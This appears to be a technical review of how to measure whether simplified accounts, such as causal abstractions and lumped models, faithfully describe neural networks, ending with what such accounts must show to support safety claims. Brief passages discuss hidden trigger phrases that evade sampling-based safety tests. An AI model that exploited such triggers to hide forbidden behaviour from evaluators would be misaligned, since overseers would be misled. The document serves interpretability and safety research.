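Researchers often simplify in stages, for example by first replacing a network with a more interpretable model and then reducing that model to a small circuit. With some common error measures, they can't simply add up the errors of the stages. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, consider a model in which two air conditioners affect a room's temperature. The first simplification removes the influence of one air conditioner, and the second removes that of the other. With both air conditioners set to maximum, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 for the two together. Rischel and Weichwald prove that the combined divergence can be arbitrarily large even if the divergence of each step is tiny.

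Their alternative is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two distributions to draw a value from. The distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that this value gives about the coin. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same value. Rischel and Weichwald define the error of a simplification as the largest such distance over all interventions on the simplified model, and prove that

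$$\text{error of both steps}\le\text{error of step 1}+\text{error of step 2}.$$

For the air conditioners, the two errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37.

This rule concerns successive simplifications of a model, not successive layers of a network. Rischel and Weichwald note that it can fail for measures based on distances between states, because a later map may move states further apart. Beckers and colleagues similarly find that if someone approximates the detailed model before abstracting it, the error can grow by the largest factor by which the translation stretches differences.

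Geiger and colleagues give a general definition of graded faithfulness that covers these measures. It leaves three choices open: how to score the similarity between the network's result and the account's prediction, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarise the scores. IIA scores a matching output as 1 and any other output as 0, then averages the scores. Beckers and colleagues use the distance between the result and the prediction, and take the maximum. Geiger and colleagues add that safety may require an account to be perfectly faithful on some kinds of inputs but not on others.

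### Why unrestricted maps can fit any account

Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction would allow any invertible function in their place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this function the alignment map. They prove that if there is no limit on it, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

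- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activation state at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation state that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

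Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy the second assumption if activations are exact real numbers. They also cite evidence that the third usually holds in practice, although it can fail for language models with very large vocabularies.

Design 2 of the adding network shows how the proof works. Let the unused neuron $L_2$ equal $y$, so that the three neurons together identify the input. In every coordinate, the alignment map assigns a unique code number to each activation state that an input produces. Each coordinate therefore identifies the entire input, so the one labelled $S$ determines $x+y$.

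Swapping the $S$ coordinate from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 3, 5) combines the codes for two inputs in a way no single input would produce. The map must turn this combination back into an activation state, but nothing restricts which one, so it can use a state that gives the output the account predicts, such as $L_3=9.5$ and $L_1=4.5$, which add up to 14. Infinitely many states give that output, so every swap can have a different one. The account passes every test, although $L_3$ still holds only $x$.

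The alignment map has become a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Lumpability has a similar trivial solution, in which the coarse map runs the rest of the network. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of swaps, so they ran experiments.

### Perfect scores on networks that cannot do the task

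The first experiments used hierarchical equality with lists of four numbers as the objects. Sutter and colleagues trained small three-layer networks, which answered more than 99% of questions correctly. They compared three kinds of alignment map: one that used neurons as they were, one that rotated them, and a nonlinear one that was an invertible neural network.

Where the network appeared to keep the results of its checks depended on the map. With rotations, the account that checks both pairs fitted the first layers much better than the third, but with the nonlinear map it fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of over 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about the task.

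One account, in which the network copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step, did fail. Its IIA stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this account too. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their nonlinear map was too small to learn it, because further tests indicated that the network's activations identified the first object. A flexible map therefore does not make every account pass in practice, but a failure may reflect the map's limited capacity rather than the network.

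The second set of experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved throughout training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The account has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names repeat in the same order or in reverse. The account uses this variable to choose the answer.

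Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, while those with 31 million and 70 million did not. With a nonlinear map, the account still reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. It also fit the fully trained small models, though less accurately. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The untrained models' activations still contain the input, and the map can supply the computation the model lacks.

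The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training. An eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training, and rotations came close only in the fully trained model. Simpler maps were therefore enough for a good fit as the model learned, which a single IIA score would not show.

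### Restricting the maps

An obvious reply is to allow only rotations. The test then depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store each concept in its own set of directions in activation space. If the hypothesis is true for the variables being tested, the restriction excludes the lookup tables but not the right map. The Pythia results give it some support, since the scores with rotations rose along with the model's ability. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but cannot turn it into a formal argument. They also note that the score with rotations sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

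Some networks do not store information this way. Language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, and small recurrent networks can store sequences in layered "onion" representations. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can isolate it by giving the variable two coordinates, but no rotation separates the layers of an onion representation. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider the linear hypothesis too restrictive, and prefer to leave the choice of map open and treat each choice as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. However, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues implies that a high IIA alone cannot count as passing such an experiment.

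A restriction to rotations does not rule out every false success either. Suppose a network has three neurons with values $(x,x,0)$, and its output is the first neuron plus twice the third. The output is $x$, and it comes entirely from the first neuron, because the second has no effect and the third is always 0. An intervention can still swap values along the direction that combines the second and third neurons equally. If $x=3$ for the base and $x=7$ for the source, the swap adds 2 to both neurons. The state becomes $(3,5,2)$ and the output becomes $3+4=7$, as if the direction stored $x$. The same happens for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, although the network never uses this direction to compute its output.

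Makelov and colleagues (2024) called such cases interpretability illusions. Sutter and colleagues report that other researchers dispute how serious the problem is, partly because the answer depends on what counts as a cause. In this example, the swap activates a neuron that no ordinary input activates, so one could detect the illusion by checking whether the changed activation state resembles the reachable ones.

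Another safeguard is to test whether a map works on new kinds of inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, and the IIA was low. A map that captures a general variable for name order should not depend on the particular names. The earlier tests used new sentences with familiar names. Held-out data therefore provides much stronger evidence when it differs systematically from the training data.

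Researchers faced the same problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from activations. A sufficiently powerful probe may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the network. Researchers responded by testing how well a probe could memorise arbitrary labels, or by weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but no solution was generally accepted. For causal abstraction, it would be sensible to report how IIA changes with the complexity of the map, alongside the same map's score on an untrained network. In the Pythia experiments, that comparison would have shown that a perfect score with an eight-layer map was uninformative.

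### Accounts that hold only on some inputs

A low IIA may mean that an account is wrong everywhere, or that it is right on some inputs and wrong on others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, handle the second case by combining several simple causal models and learning which one applies to each input. They tested this on GPT-2 small fine-tuned on two toy tasks, and the combinations described the network more accurately than a single causal model did. They also found a trade-off between how many inputs a combination explains and its IIA. Their method lets researchers set the IIA they need and find the best combination that reaches it.

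The adding network shows why this can help. Suppose it uses design 1 when $z$ is even and design 2 when $z$ is odd. If the inputs are random digits, the account with $S=x+y$ has an IIA of only 32.5% over all swaps. Within the half of the inputs where $z$ is even, its IIA is 100%. A second account with $y+z$ as its intermediate variable, held in $L_1$, does equally well on the other half. Together the two accounts cover every input, but the combined account also needs predictions for swaps where the base comes from one half and the source from the other.

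*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also divides up the inputs, to find those on which an account holds. But some divisions can make a false account look true. If a network uses design 2 for every input, sorting the inputs by their second number gives ten groups, and the account with $S=x+y$ has a perfect IIA within each. Because $y$ is constant within a group, swaps within it cannot show whether $L_3$ holds $x+y$ or only $x$. A useful group must therefore contain inputs that differ in everything the account says the variable depends on.

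The rule for sorting inputs also has to work on new ones. If researchers select inputs because the account succeeded on them, a high score is guaranteed. They should instead fix a rule that sorts inputs before any swap, then measure IIA on new inputs that the rule selects. A monitor could also use such a rule to recognise when the account does not apply to an unusual input, which might otherwise go unnoticed.

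## Comparison: where the two approaches agree and where they part

Lumpability and causal abstraction both compare a network's steps with those of a simplified model. The two approaches require the same condition if a test can replace the whole activation state at any layer with any possible state. They differ when researchers change only part of an activation state or test only some of the possible states.

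### When the conditions coincide

A single variable $X_l$ represents each layer of the network, and its value is the whole activation state that enters layer $l$. The network's rules are $X_{l+1}=f_l(X_l)$. The account also has one variable per layer, $Z_l$, with the rules $Z_{l+1}=g_l(Z_l)$, and the coarse map $p_l$ translates values of $X_l$ into values of $Z_l$. An intervention imposes activation states at any chosen layers, and the matching intervention sets the account's variables at those layers to the translated values. Constructive abstraction, as defined in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), requires the translated network and the account to agree at every layer, for every input and every intervention.

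In this setting, the account is a constructive abstraction of the network if and only if closure holds at every layer, meaning that $p_{l+1}(f_l(x))=g_l(p_l(x))$ for every activation state $x$.

Closure is necessary for constructive abstraction. If we impose any activation state $x$ at any layer $l$, the network's next state is $f_l(x)$, which translates to the macrostate $p_{l+1}(f_l(x))$. The account starts from $p_l(x)$, so its next macrostate is $g_l(p_l(x))$. Constructive abstraction requires these two macrostates to be equal.

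Closure is sufficient for the network and the account to agree at every layer, which can be shown by induction. They agree at the first layer because the account starts from the translated state. Now suppose they agree at layer $l$, so that $Z_l=p_l(X_l)$. If the intervention sets layer $l+1$, they agree there too, because the account receives the translated value. If it doesn't, the account's next macrostate is $g_l(p_l(X_l))$, which by closure equals $p_{l+1}(f_l(X_l))$, the translation of the network's next state.

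The proof compares macrostates at every layer. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a weaker test because it compares only final outputs. An account could have the wrong macrostate at a middle layer without affecting the score, as long as that macrostate leads to the same output as the right one.

Several researchers have also derived closure through work on causal abstraction. Xia and Bareinboim, in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call it the abstract invariance condition, which requires that detailed interventions have the same effects if they translate to the same intervention on the account. They point out that most definitions of causal abstraction are not well defined without it. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, distinguish ordinary constructive abstraction from a stronger, mechanism-level form in which each of the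 account's rules has its own commuting square. The proof above shows that the two forms are equivalent for a chain of layers.

The equivalence also holds for random steps. If someone may put a Markov chain into any state, requiring the account to give the right probability for each next block amounts to ordinary lumpability. *State aggregations in Markov chains and block models of networks* (2020) provides a direct way to check it. With $M$ for the matrix of the coarse map, one calculates

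$$Q=(M^{\top}M)^{-1}M^{\top}PM,$$

which averages the rows of $PM$ within each block, and then checks whether $PM=MQ$.

Weaker forms of lumpability do not hold under interventions. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) ask when one can merge values of the middle variable in a three-variable causal chain and still have a causal chain. In general, either the merged values must all have the same effect on the last variable, or their relative proportions must not depend on the first variable. Equal effects correspond to ordinary lumpability and fixed proportions to exact lumpability. Imposing a particular value overrides the proportions. In the exactly lumpable three-state chain, imposing either state of block $A$ makes the merged account give the wrong probability of leaving that block.

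An account that relies on earlier blocks has a similar problem. In the cycle $a\to b\to c\to d\to a$ from Rosas and colleagues, with blocks $\{a,b\}$ and $\{c,d\}$, the last two blocks predict the next one perfectly. But if someone moves the system from $d$ to $b$, the last two blocks are the same as if it had moved to $a$, so the account predicts that the next state will be in $\{a,b\}$, while the system goes to $c$.

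### An error that no permitted input reveals

Suppose a layer has two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the permitted inputs produce only the activation states (0, 0) and (1, 1). The macrostate is $h_1$, and the account predicts that $h_1$ keeps its value. The network actually computes

$$h_1'=h_1+5\max(0,\;|h_1-h_2|-0.5).$$

The two neurons are equal on permitted inputs, so the extra term is zero and the account is correct. The account also passes every swap of a whole activation state, because such a swap can only produce (0, 0) or (1, 1). But if we copy $h_1$ alone from (0, 0) into (1, 1), we get the state (0, 1), and the next value is 2.5 instead of the predicted 0. The opposite swap produces (1, 0), and the next value is 3.5 instead of the predicted 1.

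Closure over all activation states fails for the same reason, since (0, 0) and (0, 1) share a macrostate but lead to 0 and 2.5. Closure over reachable states holds, but only because each macrostate contains a single reachable state, so there are no pairs of states to compare within a macrostate.

Whether this account is faithful depends on what its users claim. It correctly predicts what the network does on permitted inputs, but it is wrong if users take it to mean that $h_2$ has no influence. That error would matter if someone steered the network by changing $h_1$, or if the list of reachable states turned out to be incomplete.

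### A closed macrostate with the wrong rule

Now suppose the macrostate is a pair of bits, $A$ and $B$, and each step follows

$$A'=A,\qquad B'=A\ \text{XOR}\ B,$$

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. The pair is closed, because nothing else affects its next value. An account that claims $B'=B$ is still wrong whenever $A=1$. If every test input has $A=0$, then $A$ stays at 0 and $B$ never changes, so the account is right every time. In a language model, $A$ might record whether a rare trigger has appeared in the text.

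Swapping bits between these inputs doesn't expose the error, because $A$ is 0 in all of them. Setting $A$ to 1 by hand does expose it. If $B=1$, the network's next value is 0 and the account's is 1.

Adding inputs with $A=1$ would also expose the error, but only in a test that uses the account's own rule. A test that checks whether *some* rule predicts the next pair would still pass, because the correct XOR rule predicts it. The table compares five tests on the two examples, with swaps that use only the original inputs.

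| Test | Account that keeps only $h_1$ | Account with $B'=B$ |
|---|---|---|
| The account's rule, on states that inputs produce | passes | passes |
| Swaps of whole activation states between inputs | passes | passes |
| Swaps of one neuron or bit between inputs | fails | passes |
| Whether some rule works, on all states | fails | passes |
| The account's rule, on all states | fails | fails |

### Which states a test should cover

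Only the last test in the table catches both errors, but testing all states has a drawback. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that many intervention methods often push activations away from those the network naturally produces. The resulting states can activate hidden circuits that stay dormant on ordinary inputs. This may be harmless or seriously misleading, depending on how the network responds.

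The misleading result can be a failure or a success. With the two neurons above, an imposed state makes an account fail because it triggers a mechanism that no permitted input uses. In the earlier network with neurons $(x,x,0)$, a swap along a direction the network never uses made a false account succeed.

A test should therefore start with the reachable states, because a failure there means the account is wrong about a permitted input. It should also include a margin around them, since nobody knows exactly which states a large network can reach. The account that keeps only $h_1$ would pass such a test with a margin of 0.25 for each neuron, because the two neurons would then differ by at most 0.5.

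Researchers can still learn from states further away, but they should report those results separately. If the account fails at one of these states, the next question is whether any permitted input can bring the network there. For the two neurons, this means asking whether any permitted input makes them differ by more than 0.5. Such an input would show that the account fails in ordinary use. If researchers can rule out such inputs, the failure does not affect claims about permitted inputs.

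They also need to decide which states count before they see the results. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate the danger of deciding afterwards with a dialogue about two measured quantities. One speaker believes the first quantity causes the second, so setting the second to 5 should leave the first unchanged. When the other speaker does something that sets the second to 5 and the first also changes, the first speaker objects that he must have intervened on both. She accepts an experiment as valid only when its result fits her prediction.

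Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this circular reading, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also counts as correct about interventions, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that any way of matching real actions to a model's interventions is circular if it satisfies four properties that each seem desirable. The problem seems smaller for neural networks because researchers can set neurons exactly, but someone could still dismiss each failed swap by claiming that the resulting state was unreachable or that the swap did not isolate the right variable. Before testing, researchers can prevent this by fixing the coarse map and the rule for excluding states.

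### Assumptions, errors and costs

The table summarises the practical differences between the approaches.

| | Lumpability | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | The state includes everything that affects the next step | Each of the account's variables has its own part of the network, which one can change separately |
| Inputs covered in theory | All states | All inputs and all interventions |
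| Inputs covered in practice | Recorded states, or a region small enough to analyse | A sample of interventions |
| Usual measure of error | Distance from the predicted next macrostate, at each layer | Share of wrong outputs, or average distance between outputs |
| Errors over several layers | Add up, and later layers can multiply them | The output error already includes the effects of later layers |
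| Main cost | One run per input for recordings, far more for a proof | A new run for every swap, often after a search for the right map |

Causal abstraction has an advantage when an account contains several variables. Closure treats the macrostate as a whole, so it does not separately test which variables influence which. With the XOR rule, one would have to infer from the full transition table that $A$ affects $B'$. A causal account in which $B'=B$ implies that $A$ does not affect $B'$, and researchers can test this by changing $A$ alone.

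Swaps also allow more tests with the same inputs. A thousand inputs provide a thousand recorded states at a given layer, but 999,000 ordered pairs of base and source. If the account has two or more variables, swapping one of them can create combinations of values that no recorded input contained. This helps find interactions between variables, although some of the combinations may be unreachable.

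Recording takes less computation than swapping, because one run provides the activations at every layer. With 32 layers, testing closure on 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 runs, plus the computation needed to fit any predictors. Each swap requires rerunning all the later layers, so performing 1,000 swaps at each layer takes about as much computation as another 16,000 full runs.

For whole activation states, the two approaches measure closely related errors. An output test that starts the account from the true macrostate at layer $l$ measures the combined effect of the defects from that layer onwards. Subtracting the error measured when starting at layer $l+1$ gives layer $l$'s own contribution. A series of output tests can therefore locate the layers that cause an error, even though each test measures only the error at the output.

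Closure defects also behave well when researchers simplify in stages. Suppose the matrix $M_1$ merges the states of a chain $P$ to give an account $Q_1$, and $M_2$ merges the states of $Q_1$ to give a smaller account $Q_2$. Then

$$PM_1M_2-M_1M_2Q_2=(PM_1-M_1Q_1)M_2+M_1(Q_1M_2-M_2Q_2).$$

The first term on the right is the first stage's defect after further merging, and merging cannot increase total variation distance. The second term consists only of copies of rows from the second stage's defect. The worst-case defect of the combined simplification is therefore at most the sum of the two stages' worst-case defects. Rischel and Weichwald's rule for causal models has the same form.

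### The Causal Abstraction Error

Few experiments compare measures of faithfulness on explanations already known to be right or wrong. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) compares over thirty measures on ten simulated systems with agreed explanations. In one, the ideal gas law explains the behaviour of simulated particles. Others include logic circuits, a gene network, a 6502 computer chip and a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers. For each system, the researchers also created broken versions by changing the explanation, the coarse map or the conditions, such as by raising the gas's density until the ideal gas law fails.

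The target for each metric was an error of at most 0.10 for a correct account and at least 0.15 for a broken one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many information-theoretic and functional metrics gave high errors even to correct accounts. Metrics based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct accounts from broken ones.

Méloux and colleagues also propose a new metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). Its top-down version works as follows:

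1. Choose some of the account's variables at random and set them to random values.
2. Pick a random detailed state that translates to those values, and impose it on the detailed system.
3. Run both models and measure the distance between the account's output and the translated output of the detailed system.
4. Repeat this many times and average the distances.

A bottom-up version chooses the detailed state first and translates it into an intervention on the account.

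CAE also checks unmapped variables, the parts of the detailed system that the account leaves out. Some of the tests add random noise to these variables. If the account is right, this noise has no effect, so any change in the output increases the error.

This check is close to a test of closure. Changing only the variables that the simplified model ignores moves the system between states that share a macrostate, and closure requires such states to lead to the same next macrostate. But the check measures the output instead of the next macrostate, and it tests only a sample of states.

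When researchers simplify a model in stages, the total CAE is at most the sum of the CAEs from each stage, if they measure distance by total variation and sample interventions consistently across the stages. The closure defect has a similar bound.

### Six broken accounts

Méloux and colleagues designed six small experiments in which ordinary outputs would not reveal that an account is false. The table shows whether IIA and CAE without the check on unmapped variables detected the false account in each experiment. Full CAE detected all six.

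| Experiment | Detailed system | False account | CAE without the check | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | A resource $r$ multiplies the final number of prey by $1+\gamma r$ | Ignores $r$ | missed | missed |
| Backup path | $y=m$ OR ($a$ XOR $b$) | $y=m$ | missed | missed |
| Wrong middle value | $m=2x$, $z=m+3$ | $m=3x$, $z=\tfrac23m+3$ | detected | missed |
| False cause | $m=2x+1$, $y=3x+2$ | $y=1.5m+0.5$ | detected | detected |
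| Unreachable state | $m$ is always 0 or 2, and $y$ is true if $m\ge2$ | $y$ is true if $m\ge1$ | detected | detected |
| Missing cause | $m=2x+1$, $y=1.5m+0.5$ | $y=3x+2$ | detected | missed |

The check matters because of the backup path, which has an effect only when $a$ and $b$ differ. They do not differ on ordinary runs, and interventions on $x$ and $m$ do not make them differ, so neither reveals the path. If the noise makes $a$ and $b$ differ while $m$ is 0, $y$ changes to 1 and the account fails.

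In four of the experiments (the backup path, the false cause, the unreachable state and the missing cause), the false account is right about every state an ordinary run produces. These accounts resemble the one that keeps only $h_1$. Counting them as broken makes sense if an account is meant to describe the mechanism, but a metric could miss all four and still be reliable for claims about permitted inputs.

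A closure test on recorded states would, however, detect the account with the wrong middle value. For $x=2$, the system has $m=4$ and the account predicts 6. IIA does not detect the error because it copies $m$ from the same source in both models, and both then give $z=2x+3$ for the source's value of $x$. Arguably, though, the account only expresses $m$ in different units, since it would be correct under a coarse map that multiplies $m$ by 1.5.

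Two IIA results are hard to reconcile with its usual definition. Swaps between ordinary runs cannot set $m$ to 1, so they should not detect the error about the unreachable state. In the missing-cause case, copying $m$ from another run changes the system's output but not the account's, so IIA should detect the error. The benchmark's version of IIA may differ from the usual one, so its failures here are weak evidence against IIA in general.

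### Metrics that resemble closure

Three of the other metrics are close to closure. Macroscopic invariance and behavioural causal consistency both compare detailed states that share a macrostate, and check whether those states lead to the same translated output. Macroscopic invariance changes one variable at a time, while behavioural causal consistency sets all the input variables together. Dynamic causal consistency checks whether the account predicts the next macrostate after an intervention, so it is the closest of the three to the commuting square.

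Each of these metrics failed at least one test in the benchmark, and only CAE passed them all. This is only weak evidence against closure, because the metrics' definitions have specific weaknesses. Macroscopic invariance and behavioural causal consistency never use the account's own rule, so an account with the rule $B'=B$ could pass both. They also have nothing to compare if each macrostate contains only one detailed state, as in the gas, predator and prey, magnet and computer chip systems, where the simulator calculates the coarse quantities itself and the coarse map leaves them unchanged. Dynamic causal consistency requires an exact match, so a tiny error in a continuous quantity such as pressure would count as a complete failure.

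Rosas and colleagues define computational closure using ε-machines, the simplest predictive models. Méloux and colleagues also discuss ε-machines, which they regard as a special case of causal abstraction. They do not describe implementing them as a metric, so the benchmark does not appear to test them.

### How far the benchmark's results extend

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for CAE to distinguish a broken account from a correct one almost every time, but rarer errors take more. Méloux and colleagues tested this on compiled transformers that rank the tokens in a sequence, using an account that was wrong only if the first token was the smallest. In a sequence of $\ell$ tokens, this happens with probability $1/\ell$, and detecting the error with 95% probability took about $2.5\ell$ interventions, regardless of the transformer's size.

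If an account is wrong on a small share $p$ of random tests, detecting the error with 95% probability takes about $3/p$ tests. Detecting an error that affects one test in a million therefore takes about three million. The same is true of random tests of closure, so neither approach can rule out very rare failures by sampling alone.

The score also depends on how researchers choose the states they impose. For the account that keeps only $h_1$, CAE is 0 if they impose only (0, 0) and (1, 1). It is 0.625 if they set $h_1$ to 0 or 1 and choose $h_2$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It is 1.25 if they change only $h_1$, choosing the base and the new value at random. A CAE score therefore means little unless researchers also describe the states they imposed.

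Unreachable states also caused problems in the benchmark. In the experiment that had one, adding noise to unmapped variables sometimes pushed the system into the region where the two accounts disagree. This raised the correct account's error and made that account harder to distinguish from the false one. The version of CAE without the check performed better in this experiment.

The gas simulation shows that CAE can also indicate where an account stops working. At low density, the ideal gas law has an error of 0.023 when predicting pressure from volume and temperature, and the more detailed Van der Waals equation has an error of 0.014. Above a density of 0.45 (in the simulation's units), both errors are close to 1. Small differences between scores are less reliable, because each score comes from only ten samples. Méloux and colleagues describe the Van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful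 in most conditions, but it has a larger error than the ideal gas law when predicting volume (0.052 against 0.040) or temperature (0.044 against 0.028).

There are several reasons to be cautious about applying these results to language models:

- **No trained networks.** The only neural networks in the benchmark are transformers compiled from a known program. Training may produce much messier mechanisms.
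- **Few unmapped variables.** Most of the ten systems have none, so the check has nothing to test in them. Méloux and colleagues name the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but their detailed description of the logic circuit gives it none either. The evidence for the check comes mainly from the small experiments.
- **Ready-made accounts and maps.** CAE judges an account together with a given coarse map. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still make a false account pass, as the triviality theorem of Sutter and colleagues would suggest.
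- **No independent test cases.** The researchers who proposed CAE also designed the broken accounts and chose the pass marks in light of the results. They suggest that future versions could include systems from other researchers and possibly blind evaluations.

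## Proofs: what a coarse account must show to support a safety claim

Whether an account's error is acceptable depends on what people want to conclude from the account. A safety claim can make this precise by setting a limit on the error.

### A safety claim as an inequality

Let $o(x)$ be the value of the observable on input $x$, such as the probability of a forbidden output. A safety claim names a limit $\tau$ and a set of inputs $S$:

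$$o(x)\le\tau\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in }S.$$

If a coarse account predicts $\hat o(x)$ and the true value never exceeds that prediction by more than $E$, the claim follows when $\hat o(x)+E\le\tau$ for every $x$ in $S$. For example, if the limit $\tau$ is 0.001 and the account never predicts more than 0.0002, the claim follows when $E$ is at most 0.0008. Only underestimates count toward $E$, because an account that overstates the risk can still support the claim.

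All the steps of the account share this budget. Suppose an account has 32 layers, with defects measured on the same scale as the final probability. If no layer amplifies errors, each layer can have a defect of 0.000025. If every layer can amplify errors by a factor of 1.1, the bound for layered accounts allows each layer a defect of only about 0.000004.

The budget looks less severe in logits. Let $\ell_f$ be the logit of a forbidden token and $\ell_a$ the logit of one alternative, such as the first token of a refusal. Other tokens can only take probability away from the forbidden one, so

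$$o(x)\le\frac{1}{1+e^{\ell_a-\ell_f}}.$$

If the alternative leads by at least 6.9, the forbidden token has a probability of at most 0.001. The claim therefore still holds if an account predicts a lead of 8.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0002, and overestimates the lead by up to 1.6. This only helps if the network strongly prefers the same alternative on every input in $S$.

A weaker claim bounds the average of $o(x)$ over some distribution of inputs, so it can be true even if a few rare inputs always produce the forbidden output.

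### Why a good average fit is not enough

An account can fit a network closely by most measures and still get the observable wrong. Suppose the true probability of the forbidden token is 0.002 on every prompt, which is twice the limit, and an account predicts 0.0002 but gets the relative probabilities of all the other tokens right. The account always identifies the most likely token, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the prediction is only about 0.003 nats, but the account wrongly implies that the network meets the limit.

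An account can also miss a failure that occurs only on rare inputs. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains a trigger phrase that raises the probability to 0.9, while on all other prompts it is 0.0002. An account that ignores the trigger is right on 99.9% of prompts, and its average error is 0.0009. The true average is 0.0011, which is above the limit of 0.001, so even the weaker claim about the average is false. On prompts with the trigger, the probability is 900 times the limit.

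### What sampling can rule out

Researchers can test a claim about an average without a coarse account by sampling the model's outputs. If the model fails at rate $p$, detecting at least one failure with 95% probability takes about $3/p$ trials, the same number needed to detect errors in an account that occur at that rate. So if none of 30,000 trials fails, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.0001. For a limit of 0.001, about 3,000 trials without a failure are enough.

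This result holds only for the distribution that supplied the prompts. If a trigger occurs in one test prompt in a billion, 30,000 trials have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time. The trials must also be independent. If the prompts come from 300 conversations and failures tend to affect whole conversations, the sample may give little more information than 300 independent trials, enough only to show that the failure rate is below about 1%.

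Researchers can also use sampling to bound an account's average error. Suppose they fix an account, test it on 30,000 new prompts drawn at random from a distribution, and never find an error above 0.0007. With 95% confidence, at most 0.01% of prompts from that distribution have a larger error. Even if the error on all of those were 1, the average error would be at most 0.0007 + 0.0001 = 0.0008, which just fits the budget. But this again supports only a claim about the average, which they could have tested with less work by sampling outputs. A coarse account is most useful for inputs outside the sample, and a claim about every one of them requires a proof.

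### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) appear to have made the first worked attempt to turn an account of a network's internals into such a proof, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers from different random seeds to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one attention-only layer with a single head. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of sequences.

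The networks solve the task in two steps. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number smaller by one, so the largest number usually dominates. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

Each proof consists of a program that calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights and a mathematical argument that, for any network with this architecture, the program's result is never higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by how much computation its program needs. They wrote 102 versions, which they call proof strategies, and ran them on all 151 networks.

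The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one checks simple sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network is right on these, it must also be right on mixtures of them. Still shorter proofs use two of these three numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third. The table gives some of the results, averaged over the 151 networks.

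| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Combinations of two, with a cheaper approximation of attention | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

(The cheaper approximation in the last row saves little at this size, but it would save more with a larger vocabulary.)

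The shorter proofs resemble coarse accounts because they group many inputs together and treat them alike. They assume that every input in a group behaves as badly as the worst case the proof allows, rather than requiring the groups to be closed. Differences within a group therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy.

The strength of a proof's guarantee can depend heavily on how the proof combines worst cases. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number $y$. When $y=1$, the first term is 0 and the second is within 0.1 of 10. When $y=2$, the first term is 10 and the second is within 0.1 of 0. The sum is therefore never below 9.9. A proof that finds the minimum of each term separately guarantees only −0.1, because it uses $y=1$ for the first term and $y=2$ for the second. If the proof first moves the second term's average for each $y$ into the first term, the first term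 becomes 10 for both values of $y$, and the guarantee rises to 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. This rearrangement raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Gross and colleagues also found that more faithful accounts gave better guarantees. Some proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade mechanistic explanations from any source, with a tight bound as evidence of accuracy and a short proof as evidence of simplicity.

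However, even the better guarantees are too weak to support the kind of claim above. An average network in this experiment is wrong on 0.08% of sequences, so it does fail on at most 0.1%, but the proof that checks combinations of three numbers establishes only that it fails on at most 4.7%. Of the proofs in the table, only the one that runs the network on every sequence could support the claim, and it requires no understanding of how the network works.

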